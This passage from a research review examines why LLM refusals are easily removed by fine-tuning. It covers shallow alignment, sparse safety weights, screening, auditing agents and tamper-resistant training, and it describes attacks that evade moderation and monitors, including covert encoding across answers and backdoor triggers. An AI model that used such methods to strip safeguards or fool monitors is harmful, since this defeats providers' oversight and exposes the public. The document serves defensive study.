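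One result counts against the idea that refusal is fragile simply because models learn it late and from relatively little data. Training on news articles raised Qwen's score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4, and the score was still 37.9 after further training on 100 Alpaca items. Most of what the model had recently learned survived the kind of training that removed most refusals, but this is a single comparison and the gain was small.

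Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations. They overlap, but each implies something different about what would make safety training harder to remove.

| Explanation | Why little data is enough | What should raise the amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer | Safety training that also changes later words |
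| Sparse or low-rank safety | Refusal depends on a small part of the weights | Protecting that part |
| Elasticity | The pretraining data far outweighs the safety data | More safety data |
| Safety routing | The last layers determine whether the model acts on signs of harm | Protecting those layers |
| Formulaic refusals | Stock refusals have little connection to the request | Refusals written for each request |

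### The first few words

When a model refuses a request, it usually does so in the opening words of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training changes little beyond this opening.

To test the idea, they took harmful answers to the same requests and compared how a chat model and its base model would continue them from each position k:

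Dₖ = KL( p_chat(next token | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(next token | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the harmful answer. The KL divergence is zero if the chat model and the base model give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. For Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

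The consequences are easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

Suppose safety training has cut the probability of a compliant opening to 0.1% but left the probability of the rest of the answer, given that opening, at 90%. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.09%. Raising only the opening's probability to 90% brings the whole answer to 81%. Fine-tuning would have to change the probabilities of only the first few words, and nearly every harmful example would push them in the same direction.

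The divergence measurement is only a correlation, but Qi, Panda and colleagues also changed how the models' answers began. When they made base models, which had received no safety training, start with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to as little as 1.0% for Gemma. Conversely, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when it had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it had to continue from the first 40.

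During fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, the first few tokens of each answer had the largest errors and produced the largest gradients, so training changed the model's predictions for those tokens most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A separate experiment penalized changes to the model's predictions, mainly for the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. This is good causal evidence that harmful fine-tuning works largely by changing how the model begins its answer.

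Shallowness is only part of the explanation, because deeper safety training gives poor protection against fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After that, attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded only 2.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model's safety, although in several cases less completely than before.

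### A small part of the weights

Refusal could also be easy to remove because few weights support it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama 2's chat models contributes to refusals and to ordinary tasks. They set less than 3% of the weights to zero, choosing those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. This raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

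A second experiment produced a similar result by reducing the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix can act along. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, about 2.5%, was enough to disable most refusals. Both experiments checked answers only for refusal phrases, so they do not show that the answers were useful.

Wei and colleagues changed the weights and observed the effect, so they have causal evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the model. This does not show that fine-tuning works by damaging that part, and protecting it did not reliably preserve refusal. When they froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 Alpaca items, the attack success rate was 94% with up to 48% of all weights frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten items, reducing the rate from 53% to 23% when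 they froze the most weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether a separate safety region exists. For five Llama and Qwen models, they measured how the weights changed from the base model to the chat model, and took the main directions of that change as the candidate safety region. They then fine-tuned the chat models on harmful examples or on mathematics problems. The candidate directions captured about the same share of the resulting weight update in both cases. Keeping only the part of an update along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, but this was true for mathematics as well as for harm. When the training data mixed the two, removing these directions from the update reduced mathematical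 accuracy along with harmfulness.

These findings conflict less with the pruning results than they seem to. Wei and colleagues also found considerable overlap. When they removed the weights most important for refusal without first excluding those needed for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing a few components can disable refusal even if most of the components involved also serve other purposes. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no distinct region for harmful prompts in the activations, but this need not contradict the experiments on the refusal direction. They compared the directions that account for most of the activations' overall strength, and a direction can control refusal without being one of those.

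#### A theory based on curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tried to explain how harmless data reaches the sensitive part of the weights. For a small change in the weights Δθ, they approximate the loss of a safety skill as

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in its weights in each direction. If a few directions have high values and the rest are close to zero, only movement along those few does much damage.

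Springer and colleagues prove that training on unrelated data can drift into the sensitive directions even if it initially avoids them, because the direction of each update changes as the weights change. Under their assumptions, the loss of safety then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short training run multiplies this minimum loss by 16. If training moves the weights in the sensitive directions from the start, as it probably does with harmful examples, the loss grows with the square of training time.

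The proof applies only to the early part of training. It assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safety skill, that sensitivity lies in a few directions, and that the fine-tuning task bends the updates toward them. The experiments provide correlational evidence for the assumption about sensitivity but do not test the fourth-power law. A score for how far an update overlaps the sensitive directions mostly separated damaging datasets from safer ones in full fine-tuning, though it missed a selected Alpaca set. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

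### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the size of the datasets. They call a model elastic if a little further training moves it back toward the behavior it learned in pretraining. Their central theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining data, a much smaller one D₂, such as the safety data, and a third, D₃, that is smaller still. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to the first two worsens at rates related by

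dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ), with k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

The quantity γ measures how poorly the model predicts a dataset, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The model's fit to each dataset therefore worsens at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a million times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

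The theorem simplifies how language models learn. It treats text as sequences of zeros and ones, and assumes that the model learns patterns perfectly up to a certain length and ignores longer ones. The three datasets must be independent, and the frequencies of their sequences must follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The least realistic assumption is that the model learns all three datasets together. A real model learns them one after another, and the latest data can have an influence far out of proportion to its size. The theorem also accounts for the size of the third dataset but not its content, although harmful examples usually do much more damage than the same number of random harmless ones.

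The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji and colleagues saved copies of three base models at successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Backward training produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). They also trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but their safety then fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

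These controlled experiments show that the amount of earlier training affects how quickly safety declines, but not that the mechanism in the theorem is responsible. Other work also suggests the opposite effect for safety data. Guo, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 either 256 or 10,000 additional safety examples before fine-tuning them on 100 items from Alpaca or Dolly. In all four comparisons, the models with more safety data gave fewer unsafe answers afterward. The gap was largest for Llama on Alpaca, where 59.6% of answers were unsafe with 10,000 safety examples and 85.7% with 256. Hsiung and colleagues had also found that more safety data helped. Both groups used harmless data for the later fine-tuning, while Ji and colleagues used unsafe answers, which might explain the disagreement.

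A return to pretraining also doesn't explain why some tampered models become more harmful than their base models. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, while the chat model did so for 88.9% after training on 100 harmful examples. The examples evidently taught the chat model to comply more readily than a model with no safety training. Gemma did not become more harmful than its base model after tampering.

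### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Guo, Chen and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signs of harm in place but changes how the last layers use them. They call the connection between recognizing harm and refusing "safety routing".

They first used the same kind of sensitivity measure as Springer and colleagues. After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca items, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. They also converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Both results are correlational.

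They then copied activations between the safe model and the fine-tuned one while each processed the same harmful request. Putting the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The reverse swap eliminated that preference. The 96.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, even though it comes from an intervention, because a model calculates its next word directly from the output of its last layer. Replacing that output should carry over nearly all of the difference. Swaps at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

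The routing account has an advantage over explanations that attribute the damage to particular training examples. The choice of examples affects the amount of damage, but even the supposedly safest ones do a great deal. Studies by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues had selected harmless items that were especially damaging. Guo, Chen and colleagues used both selection methods in reverse to find the 100 Alpaca items that should do the least damage. Models trained on these items still gave unsafe answers to between 52.7% and 70.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random items.

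### Stock refusals

Refusals may be easier to lose because so many of them start the same way. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama 3 8B's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with the same few words, while the most common opening among its answers to harmless instructions appeared in about 1% of them. They argue that a model can learn such a refusal as an isolated habit that depends little on what the request says.

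In a controlled comparison, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within roughly 100 training steps. The gradients, which determine how strongly training corrects the weights, were also similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence. The gradient size was only 7.3 for natural answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request, because the model already assigned such text a fairly high probability.

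The team tested which kind of refusal lasts longer by giving three base models safety training with one kind or the other, then fine-tuning them on 10,000 harmless items. The table shows the share of answers to AdvBench requests that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness before and after that fine-tuning.

| Base model | Fixed refusals | Request-specific refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
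| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with request-specific refusals, but mostly because it had started out safer. Only Llama clearly lost less safety during the later fine-tuning, with harmfulness rising 26 points instead of 38. Mistral's rose 60 points instead of 63, and Qwen lost slightly more safety with request-specific refusals. So the wording of refusals matters, but it explains only part of their fragility.

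Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also tried to predict retention from perplexity, a measure of how improbable the original model finds a text. Safety training with lower-perplexity answers tended to last longer. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 overall. The researchers treat perplexity as a rough screening tool, not a cause.

The same experiments also test shallow alignment. Some models learned to recover from a harmful opening, as in the work by Qi, Panda and colleagues. When this training used request-specific refusals, all three models were 4 to 19 points less safe after the harmless fine-tuning than with the basic version. With fixed refusals, the difference was only about two points in either direction.

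### Restoring refusal with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues used a single safety example to restore refusals in models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and the same example also worked after fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000. Recovery took no more than ten passes over the example in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't erase a model's ability to recognize harmful requests, since restoring an erased ability should take a lot of data.

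The choice of example mattered, but even a poor choice worked fairly well. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 95.2%. Each of three general refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less, while refusals about specific subjects reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. The procedure that selected the best example also compared the repaired model's predictions with those of the original safe model, so it used more information than the one example contains. For GPT-4.1, which had been trained on database queries, the team used ten examples because OpenAI's service required at least that many.

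Guo, Chen and colleagues found something similar after training on harmless data. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca items, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Making the tampered model begin its answers with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights, reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with 10,000 additional safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with 256.

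This symmetry suggests that both ways of responding remain in the weights and a little training can shift the balance between them. It fits the shallow-alignment and routing accounts well. It counts against elasticity as a complete explanation, because the single example moves the model away from its pretraining behavior, which should be the harder direction.

However, restoring refusals is not fully equivalent to removing them. One generic refusal works for almost any harmful request, whereas a useful harmful answer has to differ each time. Restoring refusals may therefore require less of the model's understanding than the result suggests. The repaired models kept their scores on mathematics, summarization and database queries, so they had not begun to refuse everything, but those tests would not show whether they had started refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

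Zhang, He and colleagues explain the quick recovery by the low rank of the safety gradient, which is the change that training on a safety example makes to the weights. In four models, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's strength. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because the gradient of a weight matrix for one example cannot have a higher rank than the number of tokens in the example, and refusals are short. The explanation is better supported by an experiment in which moving a tampered model's weights along just 20 of these directions was enough to restore its original level of safety.

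### Predicting how many examples are needed

None of these explanations predicts whether ten harmful examples will be enough for a given model or whether it will need 50. Shallow alignment and safety routing imply that the number should be small but give no formula for it. Elasticity relates the damage to the relative sizes of the datasets, but the relation includes an unknown constant, and Ji and colleagues leave the question of how much data the effect requires to future work.

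The theories that do make quantitative predictions are about the length of training. The fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues describes how damage grows over time for a given dataset. Zhang, He and colleagues prove that the number of training steps needed to restore safety is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ / μ) × log( (L₀ − L*) / ε )

Here r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves strongly, ℓ is the greatest curvature, and μ describes how reliably the gradient shrinks the remaining error. L₀ is the starting loss, L* the lowest possible loss, and ε the error that remains acceptable. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which fits the similar recovery times of small and large models. But the proof assumes that r is small and that the loss has no flat regions where training could get stuck. It also does not establish how many different examples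 the training should use.

The number of examples alone probably can't predict how unsafe a model becomes, because the training method also matters a great deal. When Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca items, it gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful requests if they changed all the weights, but only 2.4% if they used LoRA. With LoRA and 5,000 items, the figure was 44.8%. A useful experiment would hold the method and the number of training steps fixed and vary only the number of different examples, which the 2023 study did not do.

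## What data screening can and cannot stop

Data screening means checking the data that someone submits for fine-tuning and rejecting what looks harmful. (Pretraining data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of a model's first training, is a separate measure.) The provider of a fine-tuning API can screen a dataset before training starts, but nobody inspects what people do to weights they have downloaded. Some models are available both ways. Thinking Machines put the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on the hosting site Hugging Face and also lets customers fine-tune it through its Tinker service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). If such a service rejects a customer's data, the customer can still download the weights and, with enough computing power, train the model elsewhere.

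Attacks with harmless data, whether ordinary, selected or designed, matter most for fine-tuning APIs, since attackers who have the weights don't need to disguise their data. *Surgery* (2026), a proposal for safer fine-tuning, argues that because API providers also host the fine-tuned model, they are entirely responsible for its safety and may face legal liability.

Checking answers for harmful content works only if the customer supplies answers. In reinforcement learning through an API, the customer supplies a scoring function instead, so the provider has to examine that function, as Huang, Balashankar and colleagues proposed after their attack through Tinker.

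### Screening in 2023 and since

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples from their largest attack of that kind. The table shows how many of the requests and answers each tool flagged.

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

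OpenAI's own filter for fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 examples. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set it to catch only the clearest cases. But their GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, so a model available at the time could detect openly harmful training data that the filters in use missed.

Newer filters do better on such data. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), LlamaGuard, a classifier for moderating conversations with language models, flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful examples. A provider that deleted the flagged examples and trained on the rest would still be using 13 harmful ones, more than the ten that removed much of Llama 2's safety training. Rejecting the whole dataset avoids this problem.

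LlamaGuard flagged nothing in three sets of 100 harmless-looking items from the same work. This is expected of a content filter, because the individual items contain nothing harmful, even if the dataset as a whole does damage.

Providers have also added checks that run after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a test in which an automated system holds simulated conversations with the finished model. Microsoft sets the passing thresholds, and customers cannot change them. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail.

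The choice of categories affects what these tests can find. Microsoft lists the same four for its data check and its model check: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. None clearly covers malware or fraud, two of the subjects on which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals most in the 2023 experiments. OpenAI's list includes advice on committing illicit acts, which should cover at least some requests about malware or fraud.

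Providers can also limit who may fine-tune. Since July 2, 2026, OpenAI has accepted new training jobs only from organizations that had recently used a fine-tuned model, according to its *Deprecations* page. This reduces the number of possible attackers regardless of how well the filters work. But a customer may be able to turn to another provider, such as Microsoft, which has extended fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its existing customers.

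### The cost of stricter filters

A provider could catch more harmful data by lowering the threshold for rejection, but this would also block more legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's filter had rejected a classifier's training data because it included some violent items, which the classifier needed. Ayala's organization had permission to change the content filters on deployed models, but the training check still applied.

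Developers described similar problems in two threads on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same data had worked for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer reported that a model trained on a dataset had failed the safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same dataset had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. These are individual complaints about data that outsiders cannot examine, so they don't show how often legitimate fine-tuning jobs fail.

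Data screening can produce many false alarms. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset for making models more helpful. The tool flagged 10.75% of the items, including one with a reflective passage about death. When the team hid a small amount of adversarial data among HelpSteer items, the tool flagged some of the ordinary items but none of the adversarial ones.

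Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data. Qi and colleagues note that this can raise concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Microsoft says it runs its checks in private workspaces and keeps only the decision on whether the customer may deploy the model.

### The limit of checking items one at a time

Better classifiers would miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that some attacks would escape even a perfect classifier. Their argument concerns pointwise checks, which judge each training item, or each conversation with the fine-tuned model, on its own.

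A simple calculation shows why such checks have a limit. Suppose a check gives each item x a score s(x) and flags the item if the score is above a threshold t. Its two important rates are

detection rate = P( s(x) > t | x comes from an attack )

false alarm rate = P( s(x) > t | x comes from ordinary use )

If the items in an attack are individually indistinguishable from ordinary ones, a check that scores each item separately will flag both kinds at the same rate, whatever score or threshold it uses. A check that catches 90% of the attack's items would also flag 90% of ordinary ones. A more capable judge model cannot change this, because the two datasets differ only in how their items relate to one another.

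Davies and colleagues show that such attacks can exist under two assumptions. The first is that providers allow some requests containing harmful text if the task is legitimate, such as translating or classifying the text. The second is that a model's answers to such requests vary in ordinary ways that recur from one request to the next. An attacker can then use a pattern across many answers to convey information that no single answer reveals.

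Both assumptions are realistic. Content moderators and translators have good reasons to give a model harmful text, and Ayala's violent training items seem to have served a similar purpose. A chatbot's answers also normally vary. Banning harmful text only from the training data would not be enough either. Davies and colleagues trained models on data without harmful text, and the models still answered 69.2% to 98.4% of the harmful test questions correctly, as long as requests to the finished model could contain harmful text.

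In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 1,035 items, which passed OpenAI's screening. They then tested it on 61 multiple-choice questions about explosives and 39 about copyright violation. With each version of the attack, the model correctly answered 60 of the explosives questions and all 39 copyright questions. The researchers also built a stricter monitor that checked each exchange with the fine-tuned model for policy violations and for anything suspicious. With this monitor in place, the model still answered 82.0% to 100% of questions correctly without being blocked, compared with 16.4% to 34.4% for two earlier attacks.

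These results support the argument but are far from a practical attack. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, while useful instructions might run to hundreds of words. Davies and colleagues left tests of longer answers to future work, and they do not consider theirs the most practical attack on a fine-tuning API. Because they measured correct choices, their results also do not show whether the models had stopped refusing plainly worded requests.

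Other work fills that gap: several studies, starting with Qi and colleagues in 2023, have trained away refusals with data that passed screening.

### Judging data by its effect

A filter can also screen training items by their likely effect on the model instead of their content. *GradShield* (2026) scores each item by how much harm it is likely to do in fine-tuning. The scores were generally higher for three harmful datasets than for two benign ones. One of the harmful datasets contained no openly harmful material, and OpenAI's moderation scores did not distinguish it from the benign data at all.

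*GradShield* treats two datasets as benign, and one of them, Alpaca, weakened the refusals of both models in the 2023 experiments. Separating attack data from Alpaca is useful for catching attackers, but it does not show that the score can identify every dataset that weakens refusals. The score is also computed for one item at a time, so the argument about pointwise checks applies to it too.

Other defenses change the training instead of screening the data. *Surgery* assumes that the provider cannot separate harmful items from benign ones. *Antibody* (2026) is designed to reduce how much harmful examples change the model's weights. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that checks on whole examples can miss harmful material, so in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* they regulate training token by token. All these methods require control of the training process,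 so they cannot protect released weights.

### Mixing in refusals

A provider can also add its own safety examples to every customer's dataset, without having to recognize which items are harmful. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with three kinds of customer data. The table shows the harmfulness rate with no added refusals and with the largest number they tried.

| Customer data | Refusals added | Without refusals | With refusals |
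|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 100 | 91.8% | 23.0% |
| 10 designed items with no toxic content | 10 | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 31.8% | 22.1% |

The refusals made the models safer in every case, but still less safe than before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning, while their remedy only trained it to imitate refusals.

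The number of refusals needed appears to depend on the customer's data. Ten refusals undid most of the damage from the ten designed items but did much less against 100 harmful examples. A provider that has not recognized an attack will not know how many to add. Applying safety training after training on the customer's data may avoid some of this difficulty, since Zhang, He and colleagues needed only one example to restore refusals.

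### Testing the finished model

Testing before deployment can catch damage from any cause, including harmless data. Its main weakness is that a model can behave well on the test and badly elsewhere. Qi and colleagues showed this with a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger phrase. A provider that ran only the ordinary test would probably have approved the model.

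Egler and colleagues found the same problem with other attacks. Several of their tampered models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests, and the damage showed only when the models were prompted in the way the attacker intended. The provider has an advantage because it also has the training data, which may contain clues about how to prompt the model.

### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to use those clues. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and can read the training data, query the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It forms a hypothesis about what the model might learn from the data, tests it on both versions, and assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which it will reject a fine-tuning job.

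The team tested the agent on eight attacks and five benign fine-tuning jobs, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent got right at three false alarm rates. In the last row, a final auditor reviewed ten separate audits and investigated further.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
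|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined, training data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

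In the adapted test, the agent could reword the test requests to match what it had seen in the data. Replacing the standard test with this one raised detection without false alarms from 1.9% to 45.3%, which is good evidence for examining the data and the model together.

The headline figure of 56.2% detection at a 1% false alarm rate is less precise than it looks, because the 1% is a single false alarm in 100 audits (five benign jobs, each audited 20 times). A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm cut detection to 6.2%. Combining ten audits gave a steadier result, with 49.4% detection and no false alarms. But all the false alarm rates come from only five benign datasets, and a commercial service would receive a much wider variety.

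Even a 1% false alarm rate could be a burden. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were attacks, then at the headline rates the agent would catch 56 attacks and reject 99 legitimate jobs, so almost two-thirds of its alarms would be false. An attacker who gets caught might also try again with different data, unless the provider closes the account.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable, however. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful. Rejecting such a model is a mistake if the goal is to identify attackers, but may be right if the goal is to keep unsafe models out of use. Other alarms were harder to defend, such as the high risk scores the agent gave a dataset about proteins and disease because it mistook the contents for medical misinformation.

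Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing. A single audit using the training data and both models cost about $1, so ten audits and a final review would cost somewhat more than $10, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. The quality of the auditor also matters. With the same tools, and at a 1% false alarm rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. More capable models may do better, but attackers may also learn to mislead them, although the team's own attempts to distract the agent failed.

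*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) offers some evidence that audits of finished models can keep false alarms low. Its method looks for a different kind of tampering, in which poisoned training data makes a model produce biased content on a particular task. It first narrows down the tasks that might be affected and then tests those. The testing stage could detect 49 successfully poisoned models when given the task to examine, and the complete method identified 45 of them without being given the task. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models in each of three runs. When the researchers tested every candidate task instead of narrowing the list first, the method flagged most of the clean models. A loss of refusals affects many subjects at once, so these rates may not apply to audits that look for it.

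The argument by Davies and colleagues therefore undermines the case for relying on pointwise screening alone, including the monitoring of single conversations after deployment. Such screening is still useful because filters that reject openly harmful examples stop API customers from using the simplest attack, and many of the alternatives need more data or do less damage. Screening that compares items across a dataset and tests the resulting model could still detect an attack whose items each look innocent, since the attack can leave a pattern in the data or change the model's behavior. So far, though, the auditing agents built to find such signs have missed more than 40% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

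## Making released weights harder to tamper with

Screening and auditing are not possible once the weights are public, so the developer of an open-weight model has to act before release. It can try to make refusals survive later changes, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains less.

### Rehearsing attacks during training

Tamper-resistant training aims to make the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of retraining the whole model than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In many of these methods, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during safety training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version still refuses harmful requests.

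A well-known example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain, each round of TAR fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful examples for several steps and measures how strongly the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then changes the original weights θ to reduce

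average over simulated attacks of R( attack(θ) ) + λ · U(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights of the copy after the simulated attack, and R is high when the copy is more likely to give harmful answers than safe ones. U is high when the original predicts ordinary text badly or when its activations on that text have moved far from their starting values, and λ sets how much U counts. Unlike ordinary safety training, which optimizes only the model as released, TAR also optimizes how the model behaves after an attack.

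Simulating an attack in every round takes a lot of compute, which limits how long the simulated attacks can be. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, they used 750 rounds with 4 to 16 simulated steps each. A real attacker can train for much longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes longer simulated attacks practical by reusing the result of each one. Its method, PATCHER, records the total change δ that a long simulated attack makes to the model's weights θ. It then trains the model for a while to answer safely at both θ and θ + δ before simulating a new attack.

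The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three sets of harmful examples. Compared with plain safety training, PATCHER lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 56.0% to 18.2% after fine-tuning on one set and from 70.4% to 37.1% on another, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% on the third. The headline reductions of 53% to 68% come from the set where PATCHER did best. TAR did worse than plain safety training in all nine combinations of attack data and test.

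### TamperBench's tests of models and defenses

Teams that propose defenses usually choose their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data: full fine-tuning, LoRA, multilingual fine-tuning, and three versions of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. Two more fine-tune on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

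Every model failed against at least one attack, which reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. One version of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack, with an average score of 0.84, but an attacker gains little from the more elaborate methods. Simply fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

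Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defense, the worst-case scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. Under deliberate attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models usually ended up more harmful than their base versions. Both refused about equally often, so the difference apparently arose because the instruction-tuned models wrote better answers.

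Larger models were no safer after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Refusals score 0, so an average of 0.93 means the larger Llama complied with at least 93% of the requests. These tests cover only two large models, and Hossain and colleagues call them preliminary.

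#### Models with added defenses

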